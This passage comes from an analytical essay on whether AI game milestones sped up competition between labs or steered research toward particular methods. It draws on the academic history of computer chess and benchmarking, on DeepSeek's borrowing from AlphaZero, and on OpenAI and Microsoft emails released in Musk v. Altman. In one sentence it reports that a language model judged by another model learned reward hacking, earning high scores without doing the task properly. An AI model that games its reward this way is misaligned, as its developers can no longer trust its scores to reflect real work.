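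Ensmenger compares this with genetics, where the choice of the fruit fly favoured research on how traits pass between generations over research on how embryos develop. Geneticists at least gained fundamental theory. By contrast, he writes, "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared".

Ensmenger's account is convincing as a history of computer chess. He offers less evidence that chess held back the rest of AI, since he doesn't count the people or money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. He also describes plenty of competition. American and Soviet programs played each other during the Cold War, and from 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. He suggests that chess was valuable to AI researchers because it let them show progress in public when a critical British report led to funding cuts. So games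 can narrow a field while making the people in it compete, and may help keep it funded.

### Testing which program is faster

McCarthy's complaint concerned a particular game, but Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, criticized research on algorithms for hard search problems more generally. Most experiments, he wrote, resembled track meets. A researcher would invent an algorithm, test it against the established ones on standard problems, publish it if it won and otherwise abandon it. The results showed which algorithm was faster but not why, because researchers packed their programs with every clever device they could think of.

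Hooker also thought that standard problems distorted what researchers found. A set of test problems usually first appears in a paper on an algorithm that handles them well. Later algorithms have to do well on the same problems, so a method with different strengths looks like a failure. He cites a suggestion that researchers might have judged interior point methods, a family of optimisation techniques, too unpromising to pursue if they had invented them a couple of years later, after a burst of improvements to the older rival method.

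He wanted controlled experiments instead, such as one on programs that test whether a set of logical statements can all be true. These programs guess that one variable is true or false and follow the consequences, and some rules for choosing the variable work much better than others. One hypothesis was that good rules lead to cases that probably have a solution; another was that they make the remaining problem simpler. Researchers compared rules inside otherwise plain programs, and the results refuted the first hypothesis and fitted the second. Because the programs were slower than the record, the study had contributed nothing by the usual standards.

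The same criticism applies to game milestones. OpenAI Five's win over OG could not by itself show which parts of the system mattered. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar argument about current machine learning and adds that reliance on record scores favours laboratories with large budgets, because small groups can rarely afford the experiments reviewers expect.

Hooker relies on argument and a few examples, and doesn't measure how much time contests waste or what people would have discovered without them. He also doesn't claim that contests make researchers work less. His complaint about "countless hours" spent making code faster fits the Kaggle studies, where visible rankings led people to submit more. Someone who believes milestones drive competition could accept nearly everything Hooker wrote and read it as a criticism of the results of competition.

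### Benchmarks and the narrowing of AI

Koch and Peterson have the most evidence for the steering account. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and tracked the methods used in 90,000 papers that 14 leading venues published between 1993 and 2018.

From the 1960s, the US defence research agency now called DARPA gave large grants to a few leading AI groups and asked for little in return. Results fell short of expectations, and much of the funding ended in the late 1980s. In 1985, a DARPA manager named Allen Sears had already proposed judging speech recognition by a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings that their programs had never heard, the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

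The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants, a statistical program and one built on hand-written rules. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering". To general surprise, the statistical program won narrowly, and it won decisively when five more teams joined the following year. Years of debate had not settled which approach was better, but comparing crude scores did, and the format spread to other parts of AI. Researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best existing score, a custom that Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call the "iron rule" of machine learning.

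Koch and Peterson argue that this eventually produced a monoculture. In their data, the number of papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, multiplied from 2013, while the number on rival approaches stayed roughly the same, so their share shrank as the field grew. Researchers who needed a record score to publish had good reason to improve the current winner slightly, and much less reason to try something that might be easier to understand or need less data but would score worse for years.

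The data clearly show the narrowing but not its cause. Graphics cards and large datasets arrived at the same time, and Koch and Peterson say neural networks benefited from both more than other methods did. Their study also mainly covers datasets of speech, text and pictures. Extending the argument to games seems reasonable, since games also have scores and winners, but beating a champion is a different kind of target from topping a leaderboard that anyone can enter.

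The best evidence that benchmarks steer research comes from people who think this steering also sped it up. Koch and Peterson think benchmarking made the field faster because scores gave quick feedback, showed newcomers what counted as progress and spared researchers the slow process of agreeing on a theory. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, credits the monoculture with "breakneck progress".

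### What language models took from Go

Whether moving researchers into games changed the pace of AI depends partly on whether their methods were useful elsewhere. If techniques for winning at Go were useful only for Go, the work produced better Go programs but did little to advance the rest of the field. If the techniques later improved language models, the move into games research also affected how quickly language model products arrived.

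AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned in a loop. It chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores possible lines of play and concentrates on the promising ones. A single neural network guided the search by proposing moves and predicting the winner, tasks that AlphaGo had split between two networks. The search chose better moves than the network could alone, so, as Plaat explains, the program trained the network on the search results. The improved network then guided a better search. Because the program played against itself, its training also progressed naturally from easy to hard.

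Go thus brought back the selective search that McCarthy had found lacking in chess programs. But he was wrong that a program would have to divide the board into parts, since AlphaGo had no explicit rule for doing so.

For most of its history, researchers saw deep reinforcement learning as a tool for strategic games and robotics, according to *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), and the success of language models gave it a new use. One of the clearest examples of this new use is R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek started with a general language model and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer and for laying out its reasoning in a set format. The model saw no worked solutions at this stage, but it began to reconsider its steps and try other approaches. The finished version, R1,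 also learned from examples, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as o1, a leading OpenAI model.

In this training, a mathematics problem is rather like a game. Simple rules determine whether an answer is right, as the rules of Go determine who has won, and the model has to learn on its own how to reach a right answer.

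The search did not carry over as well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team tried Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but gave it up. A chess player has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model typically chooses each fragment of text from tens of thousands of options. The search therefore depends heavily on a second model that judges unfinished answers, and DeepSeek found it very hard to train a good one. Search could help a model answer questions if a reliable judge already existed, but the team could not reproduce the loop in which the search and the network improve each other.

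DeepSeek also gave up on rewarding individual steps of reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists the reasons. It was hard to define a step and hard to tell whether one was correct. When another model did the judging, the language model learned reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. A Go program avoids much of this trouble because the final score is exact.

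Others have kept trying to adapt game-playing methods to language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts tree search back into training, with the question at the root of the tree and steps of reasoning as the branches. It starts each search from the most promising point anywhere on the edge of the tree, rather than from the root. Researchers have also adapted self-play by having one model both set problems and solve them. *SPADE* (2026) describes a version in which the model earns a reward for setting problems that it sometimes but not always solves. This is an attempt to recreate the steadily improving opponent that AlphaZero had because it played against itself.

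| Technique | In game programs | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a result that rules can check | Winning or losing | Carried over: R1-Zero's rewards for correct answers |
| Learning without human examples | AlphaGo Zero used no human games | Partly: R1-Zero used no worked solutions, but began as a model trained on text |
| Self-play | The program plays copies of itself | Partly: a model sets problems for itself |
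| Tree search that trains the network | Central to AlphaZero | DeepSeek abandoned it; DeepSearch uses a modified form |

AlphaGo's influence here is easy to overstate. Rewarding a program for the final result is a much older method, which TD-Gammon used in the early 1990s. The part of AlphaGo that DeepSeek's researchers say inspired them failed when they tried it. Koch and Peterson trace language models themselves to training on next-word prediction and to the transformer, a network design from 2017, neither of which had anything to do with games.

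Still, reinforcement learning needed people who knew how to make it work at scale, and for years games were the best place to learn this. Some of those people would presumably have worked on something else if games had attracted less attention. Games therefore probably brought forward when language models could learn to reason, though nobody has shown by how much. If so, the strict version of the steering account, in which games change only the subject of research, is wrong.

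A field can speed up because everybody has better tools, without any company reacting to a rival, so faster progress doesn't necessarily mean stronger competition. The two are still connected, because a method that clearly works can bring in new competitors long after the game milestone.

### Where the predictions differ

If game milestones drive competition, a rival's total effort should change soon after one. On the resource account, it should not change unless the game is relevant to a product. Budgets should follow revenue, investors' money and the supply of chips, and should keep rising in years when no system beats a champion. The companies that react most strongly should be those with customers to lose, whether or not they have worked on games. Much of the spending that follows a milestone, by companies or governments, should also appear in plans made before it. China, for example,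 already had AI programmes before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

Under the steering account, staff and papers should move towards the winning method after a milestone while the total stays close to its earlier path, and interest in the game should fade once programs have mastered it. Koch and Peterson's counts only partly fit this. After ImageNet, the number of papers on older methods stayed level while the number on deep learning rose, so much of the new work was additional rather than the result of researchers changing subject. Some of the growth that Jin and colleagues found after scientific prizes also came from people new to publishing.

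Budgets from the year or two after a milestone should therefore be more informative than papers, but they could also be misleading. Suppose a company moves 20 people to reinforcement learning after AlphaGo without increasing its total spending. Several years later, their work improves a product, and the company hires 500 more people. The early budget would support the steering account and the later budget would support the resource account, even though both changes began with AlphaGo.

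## What OpenAI's and Microsoft's internal records show

OpenAI is the best case for comparing private plans from before and after a game milestone, because a lawsuit made many of its founders' messages public. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, later sued, accusing Sam Altman and the company of abandoning that purpose. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in 2026. In the exhibits, the founders discuss DeepMind, Dota 2 and money, and Microsoft executives discuss whether to pay for OpenAI's next game.

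GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the filings in Musk's lawsuit and described them as a partial record selected to support his claims. OpenAI (2024) published its own selection to argue that, as the title puts it, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Neither selection was made to answer a question about games. The trial didn't settle whose account of the founders' motives was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Still, the founders wrote most of these messages years before the lawsuit, so they weren't writing for a jury, though they were often trying to persuade each other.

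### Fear of DeepMind after AlphaGo

DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over the European Go champion in late January 2016. On 19 February, Musk wrote to OpenAI's other leaders that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He thought overestimating competitors was far better than underestimating them. He wanted OpenAI to hire the best people in the world and to achieve something within six to nine months that would make "key talent around the world" take notice.

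Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who became OpenAI's chief scientist, replied more calmly that the field lacked key ideas and that such ideas came from top people. He said large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less.

Two days later, Greg Brockman asked for advice about pay. His email, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, says OpenAI was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. Google was paying one researcher he hoped to hire $165,000 in cash and $600,000 a year in stock. Musk answered, "Let's go higher." He wrote that without the best people, "we will get whipped by Deepmind", which was "obviously making major progress" and was causing him "extreme mental stress".

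More money followed. In the same month, Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more than he had first budgeted because of salaries in the field and how fast Musk wanted to grow. Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He actually gave $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017.

This is the best evidence in the released documents that a rival's game milestone made OpenAI spend more. The timing fits, and AlphaGo is the obvious candidate for Musk's "major progress". But he didn't mention AlphaGo or Go in these messages, and he had been just as willing to spend before. In November 2015 he wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever other donors didn't. The day after OpenAI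 launched in December, it raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. AlphaGo probably made an existing fear more urgent, but without an earlier budget for comparison, there is no way to tell whether it made Musk's donations any larger.

Musk was still worried about DeepMind in December 2016, nine months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI might not be on a path to catch up. He wrote that making OpenAI a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because it reduced the sense of urgency. So Musk had doubts about the non-profit eight months before OpenAI's first win at Dota 2. Again, he didn't name the DeepMind work that worried him.

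### Dota 2 and the demand for compute

OpenAI already had access to cheap compute. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, for $10 million over three years. This replaced a similar arrangement with Amazon. Microsoft wanted a well-known customer for its new GPUs, the graphics chips developers use to train neural networks, and hoped other developers would follow. The draft terms covered OpenAI's research in general and didn't mention a game.

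By the following summer Sutskever valued large clusters much more. On 12 June 2017 he told Musk and Brockman that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He said a large cluster had once been useful mainly for running many separate experiments at once, so universities could keep up with Google. Now researchers could use hundreds of GPUs for one experiment. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete was 10 to 100 times larger than before.

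He used Dota 2 to illustrate the problem in his update. Each experiment already took more than 1,000 processor cores, even though it covered only the one-on-one version of the game and used extremely small neural networks. The full five-on-five game would need experiments at least ten times as large. He wrote that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months to have any chance of completing its projects. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to stop compute from being a constraint.

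In an email on 12 July, Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He estimated that this would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware could eventually be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI later defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He also estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 for AlphaGo, the same number he was asking for, though he didn't connect the two.

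Dota clearly affected how much compute OpenAI thought it needed, but this happened while the bot was still in training, two months before its first public win. OpenAI was learning from its own work how much compute a hard game required, rather than responding to a rival's milestone. Sutskever also based much of his case on results unrelated to games. Google had used about 100 times the usual compute to design an image classifier, and Facebook had trained a large image model on 256 GPUs. Those results would have pushed OpenAI towards bigger machines even if it had never worked on Dota.

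Musk acted on the request in June by phoning Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and asking for 10,000 servers for the Dota project, GeekWire reports. After the call, Musk wrote in an email only that there was "a good chance they will do it", but his lawyers later stated in a filing that Nadella agreed to more discounted compute, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. By late summer, OpenAI was using compute so fast that Microsoft expected it to use up its three-year allowance in half that time.

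### The "triggering event"

On 13 July Brockman described a meeting with Musk to Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. They had agreed to reveal the Dota bot around The International, the game's world championship. They had also discussed merging with Cerebras, a chip start-up, which led to a conversation about OpenAI's legal structure. Musk said that a non-profit had been right at the start but might not be right now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

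A week later, in his regular update, Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the next tasks and predicted that the bot would beat all human players within a month. The next day, Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018, making AI and hardware.

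The bot won its one-on-one match on 11 August. At 9:17 that evening, Musk asked the other founders to meet or talk the next day. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," he wrote. "This is the triggering event."

No other message in the released documents connects a business decision so closely with a game, but Musk didn't explain what the win had triggered, or why. The founders had been planning a for-profit company for at least a month, so the win can't have given them the idea. It probably determined when they acted on it. They knew roughly when the bot would be ready, and a company about to ask investors for a great deal of money has good reason to wait a few weeks for a public victory.

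Six weeks of negotiations followed. According to Piedmont Exedra's report on Brockman's testimony at the trial, the problem was how to raise the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars OpenAI would need for compute. Zilis noted on 28 August that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to start with much more than $100 million, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. She suggested that a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them.

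The founders fell out over control. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over AGI, and he ended the talks within minutes. OpenAI didn't create a for-profit arm for another 18 months.

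In late August, Musk's wealth manager told him he had withheld the usual $5 million quarterly donation to OpenAI, and Musk agreed that he should keep withholding it. Musk's donations had made up about half of OpenAI's income that year. The win had started discussion of a vastly larger budget, but the first change in funding after it was this cut, made during an argument about who would be in charge.

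One gift is evidence to the contrary. Gabe Newell, co-founder of Valve, which makes Dota 2, gave OpenAI more than $20 million and in 2018 was the only member of its informal advisory board. He seems unlikely to have taken such an interest if OpenAI had chosen another company's game. But PC Gamer doesn't give a date or a reason for the gift, so it could have come before the win or had little to do with it.

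### Microsoft declines to pay for the next match

Nadella congratulated OpenAI on the day of the win. Later that month Altman asked him for "a big partnership" on the five-against-five game, predicting major new breakthroughs and "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". The project would need about $300 million of compute at Azure's list prices. Altman said OpenAI could pay for some of it, "but not that much". OpenAI's total revenue in 2017, mostly donations, was about $33 million.

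PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes much of the executives' discussion, which ran from August 2017 to January 2018. They began with the existing deal, under which OpenAI was paying $0.24 for an hour of GPU time that Microsoft listed at $1.15. Microsoft had expected the deal to lose $15 million over three years. Jason Zander, who worked on Azure, liked the publicity that Altman and Musk would bring and was willing to count a reasonable loss as marketing. But when his team calculated that the new deal would lose about $150 million, he called that "a non-starter".

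Altman then made a different offer, in which OpenAI would work with Xbox, Microsoft's games division, and share its technology in exchange for more sponsorship of the Dota research. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to pay for the compute.

| Date | Proposal | Cost to Microsoft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $60 million of compute for $10 million, over three years | Projected loss of $15 million | Agreed, after Microsoft dropped a demand for promotion |
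| August 2017 | About $300 million of compute at list price, for five-against-five Dota | Projected loss of about $150 million | Declined |
| Between August 2017 and January 2018 | Partnership with Xbox | $35–50 million in additional compute credits | Xbox would not cover it |
| July 2019 | Investment in return for exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence | $1 billion, with an option for a second billion | Agreed |

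In January 2018 Nadella was still undecided. He thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any Microsoft team or partner. But he couldn't tell what research it was doing or how that research would help Microsoft get ahead, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

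Microsoft's executives worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott expected OpenAI to "storm off to Amazon in a huff" if Microsoft refused, and Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would then produce a big innovation and share it with Amazon. Microsoft was competing for cloud customers, and nobody in the published excerpts proposed that it respond to the Dota win with more AI research of its own.

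Two of the executives guessed at why OpenAI cared so much about Dota. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote, "Sam is all about gaming and beating human champions perhaps motivated by DeepMind." Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, thought the aim was to show "how AI can crush humans", as part of Musk's campaign to make people worry about AI. If Shum was right, OpenAI pursued its milestones in response to DeepMind's. But he and Horvitz were outsiders, and they disagreed. In their released messages, the founders don't discuss why they picked Dota.

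Microsoft eventually turned the project down, and OpenAI bought the compute from Google. DeepMind's parent company was therefore supplying the machines that OpenAI hoped would produce a result as impressive as AlphaGo. Google's cloud business apparently saw OpenAI as a valuable customer. That is hard to fit with a simple picture of two companies racing each other at games, though one division of a large company can easily sell to a rival that another division is trying to beat.

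### A chart of conference papers

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a major deep learning conference. The chart, which had no connection with games, showed that Google had submitted 83 papers, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had submitted 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called it an imperfect measure, since some companies cared less about publishing.

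Forty-two minutes later, Musk forwarded the chart to OpenAI's leaders. He told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that everyone except Google would become irrelevant without "immediate and dramatic action". He demanded a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. His message, prompted by a count of papers, was at least as alarmed as anything he wrote after AlphaGo.

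Brockman replied that evening that there had been two major demonstrations of working systems in the previous five years: DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot. He listed AlexNet, DeepMind's Atari program and several advances in translation and image generation separately, as breakthroughs "popular among practitioners". He added that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers, so it didn't try to increase its paper count.

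Brockman counted OpenAI as level with DeepMind, while Karpathy counted it as far behind Google. Brockman had reason to prefer his own count, since he was defending his record to Musk, an unhappy donor. Even so, he expected Musk to accept game milestones as a serious measure of who was ahead, which is one of the ways they are supposed to stimulate competition. Musk was not persuaded, and by four the next morning he had endorsed Karpathy's view that only Tesla's money offered any hope of competing with Google.

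The same email contained a new hiring plan, which makes it possible to compare OpenAI's intentions before and after the Dota win and AlphaZero.

| Planned staff at about the start of | Sutskever's plan, July 2017 | Brockman's plan, January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 120 | 100 |
| 2020 | 200 | 300 |
| 2021 | None given | 900 |

OpenAI's plans for 2020 had grown by half. Brockman believed that AlphaGo and Dota had validated OpenAI's main method, self-play, and reported that investors had a "very large appetite" for the company. This is close to evidence that a milestone changed a plan. But Musk had demanded a major expansion nine hours earlier, so the larger numbers may have been a response to him. They were also only planned numbers, and in March 2019 OpenAI's new company employed around 100 people.

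### Billions a year

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and told its staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. In November he gave Newell, the head of the company behind Dota 2, a financial reason for the decision. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI could find the resources to be a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, while Tesla had billions of dollars a year in cash flow to spend on hardware.

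Musk returned to the subject on 26 December, telling OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change, the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He also wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind. He included a link to an article and added that DeepMind was doing "a lot more than this".

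OpenAI's published copy of the email hides the link to the article. DeepMind had published its full paper on AlphaZero that month, so the article may well have been about AlphaZero, in which case a game milestone probably prompted the email. The milestone is much less likely to have prompted OpenAI's search for money. Musk no longer had a seat on the board, and Altman had already told him nine days earlier about working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. In his reply to the new warning, Altman said OpenAI had a good plan for raising the capital but wasn't carrying it out fast enough.

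Altman's earlier update also suggests that OpenAI was starting to move on from games. The company would play one last Dota tournament and then treat that line of reinforcement learning as complete, though a small group would retry the one-on-one game with a different method. Altman was already reporting fast progress on language.

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019. Its draft announcement gave two reasons: investment in compute across the field was growing exponentially, and a non-profit hadn't been able to raise enough to keep up. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions at Dota by then, so the timing alone might suggest that Microsoft invested because of that win.

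Scott gave a different explanation in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, part of the exchange *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). The email became public in the antitrust case against Google, so neither Musk nor OpenAI selected it. Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". He began to take them seriously when they built language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

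Scott's example was BERT, a Google language model that improved the company's search engine. Microsoft had BERT's design but needed about six months to train the largest version because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into products and build something larger. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points. Scott concluded that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning and wrote that he "got very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer as a good explanation of "why I want us to do this". Nadella later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives.

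This is the clearest case in the documents of one company spending a large sum because of a rival's progress in language and search. But Scott also wrote that dismissing the labs' efforts at games had been "a mistake". The labs had built data centres, chips and software on a scale that Microsoft lacked, and used them to train language models. If game projects helped to pay for that infrastructure or showed engineers how to run it, they contributed indirectly to Microsoft's decision. Scott doesn't indicate how much of the infrastructure came from game projects, and in the case of BERT it may have been very little.

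### Which documents are missing

The resource account best fits the evidence on large financial decisions. OpenAI's founders feared Google before AlphaGo and began to design a for-profit company before their own Dota bot won. Microsoft refused to pay for a more impressive game and then paid far more for language models. The Dota win did affect the timing of the founders' negotiations, and the Dota project raised their estimate of how much compute they needed. But it is hard to find a budget in these documents that a game milestone clearly increased.

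The strongest reactions also come from one person, Musk. He was alarmed by DeepMind in February 2016, by China's plan in July 2017 and by a chart of papers in January 2018. Because he reacted so strongly to many kinds of news, his reaction to a game is weak evidence that games have a special effect. Altman and Sutskever worried about the same rivals, but in the released messages they wrote mostly about hiring, chips and fundraising.

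OpenAI would have to supply some of the missing evidence. A budget from January 2016 would help to show whether AlphaGo led OpenAI to spend more, and an early discussion of the Dota project would show whether Shum was right about DeepMind. Notes from any meeting after the August 2017 win could show what Musk meant by a triggering event.

DeepMind's documents would be even more valuable, especially the budgets it sent to Alphabet before and after AlphaGo and its staffing plans from before and after OpenAI's first Dota win. A record of DeepMind bringing a project forward in the autumn of 2017 and citing OpenAI as the reason would be much stronger evidence that game milestones drive competition than anything in Musk's emails. Nearly everything in the OpenAI and Microsoft records about DeepMind comes from its competitors. In July 2017, for example, Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one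 of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. DeepMind was evidently reading OpenAI's research, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI's success at a game ever made DeepMind work faster.

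## Whether rival teams raced for the same games

Without DeepMind's internal records, the best available evidence comes from games that more than one team tried to win, because any competition driven by milestones should be easiest to see there. The relevant questions for each game are whether the teams had the same target and knew about each other, whether any of them changed its schedule or spending because of another, and what they did after one of them won.

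A change of plan is the strongest sign of a race and the hardest to find. Two teams can report the same result in the same month without racing, because both became able to achieve it at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus. Simultaneous results seem especially likely in AI research, because researchers publish their methods, train on the same public data and buy the same chips.

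Close finishing dates are also less surprising than they look. If two teams each reach a milestone at a random time in the same two years, independently of each other, there is about a 16% chance that they finish within two months of each other. Across four such games, the chance of at least one near-tie is about 50%. These numbers are only illustrative. Near-ties are also the cases that journalists remember.

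### Chess

The first match between two chess programs began when Alexander Kronrod's group at ITEP, a Moscow physics institute, challenged John McCarthy during his 1965 visit to the Soviet Union. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Stanford-ITEP Match*, the two sides played four games by telegraph over nine months from November 1966. The Soviet program won 3–1 on a slower computer. It drew the two games in which it looked three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and won the two in which it looked five ahead.

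The American side put little effort into the match. Alan Kotok had written the program as an undergraduate at MIT and then lost interest in computer chess. McCarthy took it to Stanford and improved its search, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kotok McCarthy Program*. The program still lacked alpha-beta, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move.

The match may have had more effect on other people. An essay by Michael Brudno, quoted in the wiki, says the match had no practical value but had a psychological effect similar to putting a man into space. Brudno counts only three chess programs between 1950 and 1966, but six at the first US championship in 1970 and 13 at the first world championship in 1974. He thinks publicity from the match largely caused this growth. The publicity probably helped, but computers were also becoming cheaper and more common, and programmers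 would have written some of these programs anyway.

Winning did not help Kronrod at the institute, where physicists resented the computer time he spent on games. The Communist Party reprimanded him for signing a letter defending a mathematician whom the authorities had put in an insane asylum, and the physicists used the reprimand as an excuse to force him out. His colleagues continued their work at another institute, and their next program, Kaissa, became the first world computer chess champion.

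From 1980 the Fredkin Prize gave American teams a common goal. Two of the teams worked at Carnegie Mellon University, where Hans Berliner's group built a machine called Hitech and a student, Feng-hsiung Hsu, started a smaller project that became Deep Thought. Hitech used 64 chips to generate moves, one for each square of the board, while Hsu's design generated them with a single chip. IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989, and they later built Deep Blue.

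There were two close rivals, but IBM took the lead by recruiting one of them rather than starting a third team. By 1997 its main opponent was Kasparov rather than another company's machine. Deep Blue's builders collected the $100,000 prize, and IBM turned down Kasparov's request for a rematch.

### Go

Two large companies were trying to build strong Go programs at the same time. Facebook's Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had been developing a program called Darkforest since May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). Darkforest began playing on a public Go server on 31 August. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October, but DeepMind kept the result quiet until January.

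Each company knew about the other. In November 2015 Demis Hassabis told the Royal Society that DeepMind was very close to a program that could beat the best players, Business Insider reported. The same month, the Go programmer Kierulf (2015) discussed both projects in *Go at Facebook*, though his only information about Google's was a hint from Hassabis about a surprise. In December Tian told *Wired* that the companies had a "friendly rivalry".

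The teams' published work made Facebook look ahead of DeepMind when it was behind. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) compared Facebook's networks with one from an earlier paper by DeepMind researchers and others. Facebook's best network won 72.6% of its games against Pachi, a free Go program, on a demanding setting, while the earlier network had won 11%. But DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten a professional 5–0, and Facebook's Darkforest played like a strong amateur even with a search added.

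The best evidence of a reaction comes from the hours before DeepMind's announcement. Late on 26 January 2016, California time, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted about Darkforest. The British Go Association's *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go* reproduces the post, in which he wrote that scientists had been working on Go for 20 years and "We're getting close". About twelve hours later, by Inverse's estimate, Google announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

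Facebook had also just updated its research paper. Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* (2016) suggested that Facebook had heard about the coming announcement and rushed the update, which contained several typos. An unnamed source said that people in Facebook's AI team knew of the rumours and that Zuckerberg probably did too. HAL 90210's *Guardian* column *No Go* (2016) treated the episode as a failed attempt to upstage DeepMind.

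This account is plausible, but it rests on one anonymous source and some suspicious timing. Even if it is right, Facebook brought forward only an announcement, not a research programme. Popular Science's *An Ancient Board Game Sparks New Rivalry Between Google and Facebook* counted one Facebook researcher on the problem, against 20 authors on DeepMind's paper. Tian and Zhu trained each network for about two weeks on a single machine with four graphics chips. If Facebook had badly wanted to beat Google at Go, it could have committed many more people and much more computing power.

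Simultaneous discovery explains much of the rest. Researchers had tried for years to predict Go moves with neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever had co-written a paper on the idea in 2008. By 2015 much deeper networks were working well on images, and a Go board is easy to treat as a 19-by-19 image. Facebook trained some of its networks on the same public collection of about 170,000 games that the earlier DeepMind paper had used. Tian and Zhu presented their work as an extension of that paper and of one by Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, who had built a similar network. DeepMind's publications therefore probably did more to advance Facebook's work than its secret win did.

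Teams in China and Japan reacted to AlphaGo much more openly. About two weeks after Lee Sedol's defeat, Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google’s AlphaGo* (2016) carried a Reuters report that the China Computer Go team would challenge AlphaGo by the end of the year, but it gave no details. In Japan, the internet company Dwango announced in March 2016 that it would back the developers of Zen, one of the strongest existing programs, to try to catch up with AlphaGo. A year later, the Chinese company Tencent's program Fine Art beat Zen's successor in the final of a leading computer Go tournament in Tokyo.

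None of these programs got a public match against AlphaGo before DeepMind retired it.

### Poker

The two poker results came close together. DeepStack beat professionals in December 2016, and its developers released their paper in early January 2017. Libratus played its 20-day match that same month, finishing on the 30th.

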